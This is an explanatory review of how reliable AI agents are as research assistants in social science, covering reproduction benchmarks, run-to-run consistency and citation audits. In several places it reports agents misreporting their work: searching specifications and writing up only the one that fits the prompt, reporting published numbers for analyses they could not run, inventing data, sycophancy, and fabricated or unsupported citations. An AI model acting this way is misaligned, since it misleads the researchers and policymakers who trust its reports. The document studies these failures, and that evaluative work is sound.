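# How reliable AI agents are as research assistants in social science and policy analysis

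## What research agents do and what it means for them to be reliable

An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps, uses tools such as web search or code execution, and acts on the results without a person directing each step. Social scientists and policy analysts use agents to search the literature, assemble datasets, write and run statistical code, interpret the output and draft reports. How much to trust the result depends on the stage of the work, because an invented reference and a badly merged data file need different checks.

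### Chatbots, coding agents and deep research agents

A chatbot answers one message at a time. If a user wants a regression (an estimate of how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed), the chatbot writes the code, and the user runs it and copies any error message back into the chat. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs the code itself and corrects it when it fails.

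*AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025) explains how agents use tools. The language model receives the user's request and a list of available tools. When it needs a tool, it generates text naming the tool and the inputs. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, calls the tool and returns the output to the model, which then continues. In one example, the user types a single sentence asking for a plot of US unemployment against inflation. The agent downloads the data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, writes a Python script to plot them, and saves the chart. *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, by the political scientist Pepinsky (2026), describes the same sequence for a survey dataset. Claude Code loads and cleans the data, runs the regressions, and saves the tables and figures. If the user has not specified a statistical model, Claude Code guesses, "usually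 correctly" in Pepinsky's view.

A deep research agent searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. According to Korinek, a lead agent splits the question into subtasks, passes them to subagents that search in parallel, and compiles their results, which sometimes draw on more than 500 web sources. Korinek found that these systems were most useful on topics with a large literature and had trouble identifying the important papers on new topics.

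Being able to run and revise code makes AI models more reliable at statistical tasks. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six major models 40 such tasks in three programming languages. The models succeeded 84% of the time as chatbots and 97% of the time as agents, at 3.4 times the cost. Agents eliminated almost all of what the economists call loud failures, where the script crashes or returns an incomplete result, but only about half of the silent ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong number. This is probably because an error message alerts the agent to a problem, while a wrong number can look plausible. Most of the remaining errors are therefore the kind a user is least likely to notice.

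### How many researchers use them

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) has the most detailed figures for social science, from a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used coding agents, compared with 6% in public health and communication and 4% in education. Doctoral students and postdocs used them at more than twice the rate of tenured professors.

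Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, funded the study jointly with the Gates Foundation and donated the Claude Code accounts. Lyttelton and Wilmers, who ran the study at MIT, offered potential participants a $10 gift card for the first survey and told them that half of those taking part would get two months of Claude Code. Such an offer attracts people curious about AI, and Anthropic itself expects that respondents used AI more than non-respondents did. But the question covered only tools that run from the command line, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app. The 20% is best taken as a rough figure for interested researchers at one moment.

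*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the researchers surveyed had doubled to 40% by October 2026. In a randomised experiment, the team gave Claude Code to 400 researchers who had not yet adopted a coding agent and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks, which means rerunning an analysis under different choices to see whether the result holds (39% against 28%).

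None of this measures error. Anthropic did find that a language model used as a grader scored the work of researchers who chose to adopt agents higher than that of non-adopters, but early adopters may have already been producing better-rated work before they used agents.

Figures from outside social science also suggest that AI use is common and growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists across disciplines. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and respondents described substantial demand for ways to verify its output. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the number of active Codex users of all kinds rose more than fivefold during the first half of 2026. These figures also come from vendors.

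Readers may not be able to tell which papers involved an agent. *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?* (Stuhler, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of surveyed sociologists supported mandatory disclosure statements in journals, but only 22% trusted such statements.

### One policy question, stage by stage

Research agents are well suited to studying whether universal postal voting, in which the authorities mail a ballot to every registered voter, changes turnout, because the data are public and the design is familiar. Counties in several US states switched to postal voting in different years, so an analyst can compare the change in turnout in counties that had switched with the change in counties that had not yet done so. Andy Hall, a political scientist, used AI to extend his own paper on the subject in an hour and later compared the result with an extension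 done by hand. He discussed this work with Grossmann (2026) in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*.

The agent starts by searching for earlier studies. It may produce a fabricated citation, which refers to a work or web page that does not exist. It may also produce an unsupported citation, which refers to a real source that does not contain what the report attributes to it, as when a study of parties' vote shares is cited as evidence on turnout. A reader can detect a fabricated citation with a quick search but has to open the source to detect an unsupported one. Missing studies are even harder to spot because the report contains no reference to check.

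The agent next collects turnout for each county and election, and the date on which each county switched. Some counties will be hard to code. One might have mailed ballots to everyone for a primary but not for the general election that followed. If the agent settles such cases one at a time, it may code two identical counties differently. Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026) address this in *Deep Research on a Loop* by separating design from implementation. The researcher first fixes the variables and the coding rules, and agents then apply them to every unit, for example every country in every year. Fixed rules do not help if the numbers are false. Korinek more than once saw chatbots generate plausible-looking data when they could not reach the data they were trying to fetch.

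Then the agent writes the code for the analysis. *On AI for Quantitative Social Science* (Rainey 2026) examined several replication archives in political science, where researchers deposit their data and code, and found that a typical project has between 500 and 2,500 lines of code. Any of those lines can contain an error. Suppose the turnout file has "St. Louis County" and the postal-voting file has "Saint Louis County". A merge on county names drops the county, the script finishes normally, and the regression returns an estimate that leaves the county out.

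Rainey sets three requirements for getting from dataset to paper: the researcher made reasonable decisions, the code carries them out, and others can easily check that it does. In the case of the lost county, the code failed to carry out a decision. A researcher could find this error by counting rows before and after the merge, but not by thinking more about research design.

### From an estimate to a verdict

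After the analysis, the agent interprets the estimate, which is the number the analysis returns, and states a verdict, which is its conclusion on whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

Suppose the regression estimates that postal voting raised turnout by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. The standard error measures how much such an estimate would typically vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1, or from 0.04 to 3.96 percentage points. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated samples. The p-value, here about 0.046, is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is significant by a small margin.

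However, counties in the same state share candidates, campaigns and weather, and a formula that allows for this might put the standard error at 1.2. The estimate is still 2 points, but the interval now runs from about −0.35 to 4.35 and the p-value is about 0.10, so the result is no longer significant by the usual convention. An agent that now writes "postal voting has no effect on turnout" has misinterpreted the result, because the interval still includes a rise of 4 points, which would matter a great deal in a close election. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a p-value of 0.046 as a 95.4% chance that the effect is real. The p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true.

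### Why searching over specifications matters

The formula for the standard error was one choice among many. A specification is one complete set of such choices, covering the sample, variables, controls, statistical model and standard errors. Two measures of turnout (as a share of registered voters or of eligible adults), three selections of elections, three sets of control variables, two statistical models and two formulas for the standard error already give 72 specifications, and a competent analyst could defend most of them. Methodologists call this latitude researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking is trying several specifications and reporting those that give the wanted or statistically significant result.

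A short calculation shows the damage. Suppose postal voting truly has no effect, and an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that a single test correctly finds nothing is 0.95. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An analyst who reports only the best of the 20 will therefore find a "significant" effect about 64% of the time, although none exists. An analyst who wants a rise in turnout and discards significant falls will still find a significant rise about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975^20).

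The figure is illustrative. Real specifications share most of their data, so their results are correlated and 20 of them give far fewer than 20 independent chances. If all 20 were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 5%. When the test statistics are jointly normal, as they roughly are in large samples, the true probability lies between 5% and the illustrative figure. Its exact value depends on the dataset, and a reader who sees only one regression can't work it out.

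People p-hacked long before language models, and anyone who can program can write a loop over 72 specifications, but an agent can run such a search without the user asking for it or knowing about it. In *Claude Code 53*, an econometrician who writes as causalinf reports that Claude Code searched over specifications during work on a paper and wrote up only a method that fitted the prompt. This is one user's account, without a count of how often this happened, but it shows how the write-up can introduce an error even when every regression is correct. The same search would have been a robustness check if the draft had included the other attempts.

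Errors can also compound through a multi-agent workflow and reach the final output undetected, as Korinek warns. For example, a wrong switching date from the data stage leads to a wrong estimate, which then appears in a fluent paragraph about turnout with nothing to show where the error came from.

### Accuracy, consistency and independence

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and an agent may have one without the others.

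Accuracy is agreement with the right answer, so measuring it requires knowing that answer. Published results can serve as a substitute. In a reproduction, the agent tries to recover a published result from the same data, with or without the original code. In a replication, it tests the published claim on new data. Reproduction is the cleaner test of an agent, since a failed replication may mean only that the original claim was false or does not hold elsewhere. Even a successful reproduction is limited evidence of accuracy, because an agent can do the computation properly and still reach a wrong conclusion if the original result was flawed.

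An agent is consistent if the same request gives the same result each time. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) made 480 attempts at one analysis of government appointments in a Canadian province, using six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3. They ran each configuration ten times. Identical settings gave different estimates, even when the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, was set to zero. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but the estimated slopes varied in size and sign, and a few attempts could have led to the opposite conclusion. Much of the variation came from how the code sorted records, broke ties and treated missing values when preparing the data.

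The models in this test wrote code in a single pass and could not revise it, so the result may not carry over to coding agents, especially newer ones. Variation is also not always a fault. Human teams with the same data and question reach different results too, and where several specifications are defensible, a spread of estimates fairly represents the uncertainty. Variation becomes a problem when a user runs the agent once and treats its answer as the only one. Cui and Alexander recommend repeated independent runs, with models from at least two providers. This would reveal the effect of a tie-breaking rule that changes from run to run, but not a mistake that every run makes, such as losing Saint Louis County.

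The third property is independence from the user's wishes. A reform group and its opponents should get the same answer about postal voting from the same data. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want rather than the one the evidence supports, threatens this independence. Repeated runs offer little protection because each uses the same prompt, with the same hint about the answer the user wants. To detect sycophancy, an experimenter has to change the wish the prompt conveys while keeping the data and the question the same.

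Early results suggest that a prompt can influence an agent's work at more than one point. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) used subtle changes in the prompt to nudge Claude Code and Codex toward searching for confirming specifications. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that inserting a researcher's prior belief into the prompt changed the methods the agents used and how they described their findings. The aggregate estimates and final verdicts did not change, so a check that compared only the numbers would have missed the effect.

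## Tests with known answers: can agents reproduce published findings?

Testers can draw many questions with known answers from published papers that have public data. A reproduction benchmark is a collection of these questions with fixed scoring rules.

The same agent can score close to zero on one of these tests and 100% on another. Most of the difference comes from whether it has the study's original code and how closely its answer has to match the published result.

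### How researchers build the tests

Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench from papers on 13 topics, such as polarisation, misinformation and inequality, most of them in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals. They discarded papers without public data and code, ran the remaining code by hand three times, and kept only results that matched the published ones on every run. This left 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, from which they wrote 221 tasks. A typical task is to report a coefficient from a table to three decimal places, or to name the measure with the largest effect in a figure. For ten tasks, the archive lacks the necessary data and the correct answer is "No Data".

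The agents got the data and code but not the paper. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files, and the agents had no web access, so a model could have encountered the published numbers only in its training. Hiding the results matters because agents with access to them often copied them in early trials for another benchmark, reported in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026).

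Scoring then only requires comparing the agent's answer with the published one. A paper counts as reproduced only if the agent gets every task for that paper right.

### Rerunning the original code

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, averaged over three runs. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

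Claude Code's success rate is lower for whole papers than for single tasks mostly because a paper requires several correct answers. Papers have about four tasks on average, and an agent that gets 93.4% of tasks right, with errors scattered at random, would get all four right about 76% of the time (0.934^4). At the same rate, a researcher who needed thirty numbers would receive a fully correct set only 13% of the time.

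Codex's errors clustered by paper, because a script that won't run can make it fail every task for that paper. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the original author's computer. Claude Code repaired all such problems by itself. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong.

The 31-point gap is between particular versions of Claude Code and Codex, which were given different prompts. Codex scored only 47.2% with the prompt that Claude Code received, so Alizadeh and colleagues wrote it a longer one that told it to build a new script and to convert code from Stata, a commercial statistics package, into the free language R.

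Scores a year earlier were much lower. REPRO-Bench, which Hu and colleagues published in July 2025, covers 112 social science papers, and the best agent scored 36.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the task was harder, because the agent had to read the paper, examine the data and code, and grade on a four-point scale how well the main findings reproduced. The set also included papers that reproduce badly, so some of the rise from 37% to 93% reflects an easier test. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that has since achieved the best overall performance on REPRO-Bench by separating code execution from grading.

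In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) randomly sampled 384 quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025, instead of choosing papers known to be reproducible. Claude directed the work, for example by deciding how to repair a broken file path, while fixed scripts did all the computing. The workflow then compared every coefficient in the main regression tables with the output of the code.

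Of the 384 papers, 251 had usable data and code. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of those, which is 94.4% of the papers with usable materials and 62% of the whole sample. Nearly all the other papers had either no public archive or restricted data, problems no agent could have overcome.

The 94.4% figure is somewhat too high, for two reasons. Xu and Yang improved the workflow as they met new kinds of failure, so it was not a clean test on unfamiliar material. They also matched only the coefficients, because papers report standard errors inconsistently. A paper could therefore count as fully reproduced even if the code returned different standard errors that changed which results were significant.

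### When the correct answer is "No Data"

Given only the data and the code, both agents in SocSci-Repro-Bench recognised all ten tasks that they could not complete. Alizadeh and colleagues then added the PDF of the original paper. In a further test, they also added a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. The prompt presented this as a way to report uncertainty transparently.

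| What the agent received | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Codex, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, ten "No Data" tasks | Codex, ten "No Data" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and PDF | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, PDF and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When given the paper's PDF, Claude Code often reported the published number for an analysis it had no data to run. This is a serious failure in an agent meant to check whether results reproduce, and nothing in the prompt had encouraged it. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the confirmatory prompt, but Claude Code's score had already fallen by the full amount once it had the PDF. The confirmatory prompt does seem to have made Codex worse, lowering its score from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18. The sample is small,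 with only ten tasks run three times each.

The scores on the full set can't show that the prompt did no harm elsewhere. Apart from the ten "No Data" tasks, the benchmark contains only results that the original code reproduces exactly, so the published number is always correct. An agent that abandoned the code and tried specifications until it hit the published figure would get full marks. For the same reason, the scores can't show why Codex improved from 65.4% to 74.1%. It may have worked harder at repairing broken code, as the researchers suggest, or it may have taken more answers from the PDF.

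Anyone using an agent to check a paper's results should therefore withhold the paper until the agent has reported its own numbers.

### Writing the code from a description

A researcher with a new dataset has no finished code for an agent to rerun. Kohler and colleagues tested agents in a situation closer to this one, using 48 economics and political science papers already reproduced by the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published studies.

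A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its data, variables and regressions, leaving out the results. It also copied the results tables, and the researchers blanked every number in them. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. Automated checks tested whether agents had opened forbidden files or typed numbers directly into their code.

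The three best agents matched the sign of the published coefficient 85% to 91% of the time, while always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the coefficients from the best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode (an open-source program for coding agents), fell within the 95% confidence interval of the published estimate.

Falling within the confidence interval is a lenient standard here, because the agent has the same sample as the authors and should get the same number. In the postal-voting example, where the estimate was 2 points, a result of 0.1 points would still fall inside the interval. On a stricter measure, even the best agents earned the top grade on only about a fifth of the papers. For a single number, that grade requires a result within 2% of the original.

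These percentages also leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. The best agent produced 86% of all the coefficients. If the missing ones counted as failures, its rate of matching signs would fall from 91% to roughly 78%.

The program around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.4 matched 91% of signs in OpenCode but only 75% in a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it took longer, cost more and spent many more steps reading files and running code. Results also varied between runs of the same agent. When Kohler and colleagues reran Claude Code and Codex on 20 papers, coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs.

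A second model most often attributed the discrepancies to papers leaving out or misdescribing a step in the analysis. One paper, for example, did not say how its data coded political parties, and Claude Code treated 100 as the code for Democrats when the correct code was 200. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the discrepancies were real, but they agreed with the model about the cause in only 33 of 49 cases, so the ranking of causes is tentative.

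### Four choices missing from the paper

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports a smaller test that shows more precisely how much access to the original code helps. Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, tried to recover 72 published coefficients from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The same team also used that paper's question in its experiment on prompts. The agents worked at five levels of information, from little more than the research question and the data up to the full paper and code.

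An exact match required the same odds ratio (how much the odds of supporting a policy change with immigration), z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) and stars marking statistical significance. When they had the code, both agents matched the published results except for a misprint in the original table, which shows two stars instead of one for a coefficient.

Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly, whatever other information it had. Codex matched 1.1% from the description of the methods and an average of 39.4% when it also had the model specification and the results. In that second condition, two of the five runs matched at least 95.8% and the others clustered near zero. In the successful runs, Codex may have worked out which Stata routine the authors used. It may also have adjusted its code until the numbers agreed, since it had the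 results to compare against.

Sign and significance were much easier to reproduce. Given only the methods, Claude Code got both right for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. Both agents exceeded 91% when they were also given the statistical model.

Much of the remaining gap came from four choices that neither the paper nor its supplement mentions:

- In the 1996 survey, the value 999,996 in the income variable means that the person gave no answer. An analyst has to decide how to treat it.
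- People outside the labour force have no value for self-employment, so the analyst has to assign one or lose them.
- The 1996 and 2006 surveys code education differently, and the analyst has to fit both into the paper's three categories.
- The regression includes an indicator for each country except one, and the analyst has to pick the one to leave out.

The authors' code settles all four. Without it, agents made different reasonable choices from run to run, and the sample for a single outcome changed by as many as 1,000 respondents. A careful human would have had to guess too. Similarly, when a researcher delegates an analysis, the agent will make any choice the instructions leave out, and may make it differently next time.

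### Reaching the conclusion without the number

Larger tests show the same gap between conclusions and estimates. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, a dataset and the full paper for each of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, the agent had to test the claim five times with its own code. To compare different kinds of analysis, the researchers converted the results to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their means in standard deviations.

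The agent produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. In the other 169, it reached the paper's conclusion 80% of the time, but its average estimate came within 0.05 of the published effect in only 24% of studies and within 0.20 in half. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did somewhat better on the estimates, with 34% and 31% within 0.05, and about the same on the conclusions. Not every mismatch is an error, because some datasets came from later replications, in which the effect itself may have been smaller.

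Human analysts had previously reanalysed 82 of these studies. They reached the original conclusion in 83% of them, compared with 95% for the agent, and their estimates came within 0.05 of the published effect in 28%, compared with 40% for the agent. These results don't show that the agent is the better analyst, because the humans were free to choose any defensible method, while Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used a narrower range of methods, closer to the paper's.

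Removing the methods section made no difference to the share of close estimates, and supplying only the abstract lowered it from 24% to 22%. More information helped a great deal in the 72-coefficient test, but here the prompt called for one reasonable analysis of the claim, which could differ from the authors' own. The agent apparently worked mainly from the claim and the variables in the dataset.

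Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on medical research. They split 20 papers based on a US cancer registry into 2,190 separate claims. The agent wrote its own code and reproduced 77.4% of them, with a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one. Of the 420 claims that it failed to reproduce, about 60% involved unavailable or revised data, and only 48 (about 2% of all the claims) were clearly the agent's own errors. The agent had the full paper, including the results, so it could tell when its numbers were off and try again, which a researcher with a new question cannot do.

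### New data and claims that fail

The claims in the 180-study test came from the papers' own findings. An agent that answered "supported" every time would have scored very well on conclusions, so a high score there does not show that an agent can recognise a false claim.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies that human teams had already tried to replicate on new data. The new data showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original for 20 of the studies, but not for the other 19. An agent that always predicted that a study would replicate would therefore be right about half the time.

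The agent starts with the paper and one claim. It has to extract the details of the study, search the web for suitable new data, write down its plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim held up. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the assessment includes whether the agent kept to its plan. The researchers supplied the data for the later stages so that a failed search would not spoil the rest of the test.

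The agents could design and run the analyses but struggled to find new data. The models were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well search better. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed a trade-off that is less likely to disappear with newer models. Translating the original code into Python led to fewer crashes but could lose information and produce wrong output with no visible sign of failure.

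### Memory, selection and design

Many of the papers in these tests were public before the models finished training, so an agent might remember a result instead of computing it. The evidence suggests that memory explains little of the agents' performance. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code did slightly better on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%). When Alizadeh and colleagues had it guess where the anonymous files came from, it correctly identified the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of papers. Kohler and colleagues also found no significant difference between older and newer papers, though they had only five of each.

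Knowing a paper's identity may still help agents reproduce its findings. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that names the papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100%. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed the names, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. They take the drop as a sign that the agents had been retrieving answers. However, Codex began to fail outright on about one task in six, so some of the drop may have come from code that no longer ran after the names were removed.

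The selection of papers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the scores to ordinary research. SocSci-Repro-Bench and the 48-paper test include only work that humans had already reproduced. The datasets are final versions that someone has usually cleaned and labelled. A policy analyst may have a folder of spreadsheets from twelve agencies that nobody has cleaned or labelled, and no published score measures how often an agent would handle it correctly.

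These tests also penalise an agent that corrects a mistake in the original study. If a merge error had dropped St. Louis County from a turnout study, an agent that reran the original code would score 100%, and one that restored the county would be marked wrong.

Designing an analysis requires judgement about which choices are defensible, and there is seldom a known answer to score that judgement against. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this judgement on 579 findings that their agent had fully reproduced. They asked the agent to propose reasonable alternatives to the original choices and rerun the analysis. The agent flagged 55 findings as open to a major change. Experts reviewed ten of the 55 and concluded that in nine, the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative would change the result in an important way. The tenth needed further review. The agent could carry out the alternative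 analyses, but it was much less reliable at judging which gave good reason to doubt a result.

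## Audits of literature reviews: false citations, missed studies and overstated findings

Literature reviews are harder to score than regressions because two competent reviewers can cite different papers and both be right. Auditors therefore check the parts that have a right answer, and most start with the citations. Some also compare the agent's list of studies with one that experts compiled, or its summaries with the original papers.

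### Four questions about each citation

Suppose an agent's report contains the sentence "Postal voting raised turnout by 2 percentage points", followed by a link. An auditor can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the link open?
3. Is the source on the topic?
4. Does it support the sentence?

A program can answer the first two questions for thousands of links with almost no effort. The third takes a glance at the page. The fourth takes careful reading, because the study might have measured turnout only in primaries, or found a 2-point effect in one state and none in two others.

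A dead link does not prove that a citation is fabricated, since ministries and newspapers move or delete real pages, and a page that does load may not support the claim it is cited for. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, adds the reliability of the source as a further check. It reports that no current benchmark checks the citation, the cited passage and the quality of the source for the same claim.

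DeepResearch Bench, an early benchmark of 100 research queries from 2025, scores the quality of a report separately from the number and accuracy of its citations. ReportBench, also from 2025, used published survey papers as its standard. Several of the 2026 audits took their queries from DeepResearch Bench, which covers mainly finance, science and technology, so most of the evidence on citations comes from outside social science.

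### Sources that do not exist

Wholly invented references have become much rarer. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by the researchers Haman and Školník. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT for a literature review, found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which found real and influential papers, and they recommended ChatGPT.

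An audit of business research supports the same conclusion. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a system of agents for that field, checked 20 literature surveys from each of several systems by looking up every citation in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. It reports that its own system invented none of its 894 references, while two rivals invented five and two. But about 40% of the real references from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, a problem that checking only whether references exist would have missed.

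Policy reports also cite web pages, which CrossRef does not list. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave in answer to the DeepResearch Bench queries. It classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy to show that the page had once existed. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses were dead and 3% to 13% counted as invented. The archive has gaps, so some of the "invented" pages may have been real.

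The two deep research agents in this test invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The higher rate comes from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The audit therefore shows a problem with one product, now superseded, rather than with deep research agents in general.

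Rao and colleagues also asked three somewhat newer models 2,177 expert-written questions from 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Dead links are the easiest citation error to repair, and the share fell below 1% for all three models once they had a tool for testing their links.

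### Real sources that do not support the sentence

Results are much worse on the fourth question. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models with web search on 130 research queries. A program paired each sentence in the models' reports with its cited link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

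For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the sentence that cited them. The pattern was clearest for GPT-5.4, with nearly all its links working and 94% leading to relevant pages, but only 48% of its citations supporting the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this last measure, at 77%. A reader who only checked that a few links led to pages on the right subject would trust either model far too much.

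A fair amount of what failed this strict test was probably true but badly sourced, so these scores do not mean that half the sentences were false. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence, if the page did not mention the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the link was meant to cover them all. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

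Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls an agent could use to search, from 2 to 150. As the number of calls rose, the share of cited facts supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. The shares of working links and relevant sources both stayed above 92%. GPT-5.4's support rate fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, then slowly to 37% at 100 calls and sharply to 17% at 150.

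Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The more pages an agent has read, they argue, the more easily it mixes up which fact came from where. Alternatively, an agent with more material may write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Longer searches did not improve citations, although most users would expect a "deep" setting to do so.

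Newer models still overstate what their sources establish. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether particular research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted, so they were very likely new. In 43 cases, an answer claimed that an earlier paper settled the question or differed from it in only one important respect. In 34 of those cases, the paper did neither. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of these 34 claims.

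The models could usually recognize that a question was unstudied, but their ordinary answers still overstated how much of it earlier work had answered. When forced to answer yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the 40 questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Most of the others acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. A doctoral student who asked whether anyone had studied postal voting in school board elections might abandon a good project after such an answer. All the accepted-paper questions were in computer science, and the effect could be larger or smaller in fields with older literatures and less standard terms.

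### How false citations arise

A language model can write a reference without looking anything up. Its training data contains millions of references, so it can produce a likely author, journal and web address much as it completes any other text. Rao and colleagues found that the archive had no copy of any of the dead addresses cited by four of OpenAI's search models, which suggests that the models composed those addresses instead of retrieving them.

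Models rely less on memory when they can search the web, but they still use it. Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper in the material given to the models with one that shared only the topic. The models still named the missing paper in some answers. They described the question as partly studied in 81% of those answers, compared with 17% of the rest.

Agents also cite pages that they have only partly read. A paywall may block the full text, or the software may cut a long document short before passing it to the model, leaving out a table or limitation that qualifies the main finding. In an extreme case described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running the model MiniMax-M3 collected 8,729 records for a systematic review, which is supposed to find and assess all the relevant studies by fixed rules. Fewer than half the records had an abstract, 41 attempts to open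 pages failed, and the agent screened most of the records on their titles alone.

Reading only the abstract may exaggerate findings less in social science than in other fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used the open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. In the social science and humanities journals, the two were about equally strong. Even so, an abstract leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge a study.

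The design of deep research agents creates more chances for error. In a typical system, a searcher component reads web pages and extracts or summarises passages, a researcher component combines these into notes, and the lead agent, or orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. The "2 percentage points" in the postal-voting report may have passed through three rounds of rewriting, and the model that wrote the final sentence may never have been given the text of the study.

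Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three leading open-source systems by comparing each component's output with its input. Components that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, and in MS-Agent under 1% of their sentences had one. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the one that wrote the research notes did so in 71%. Part of this gap comes from the models, since AI-Q uses a small one to write the notes. But even within AI-Q, only 4% of passages taken from a single document had mistakes.

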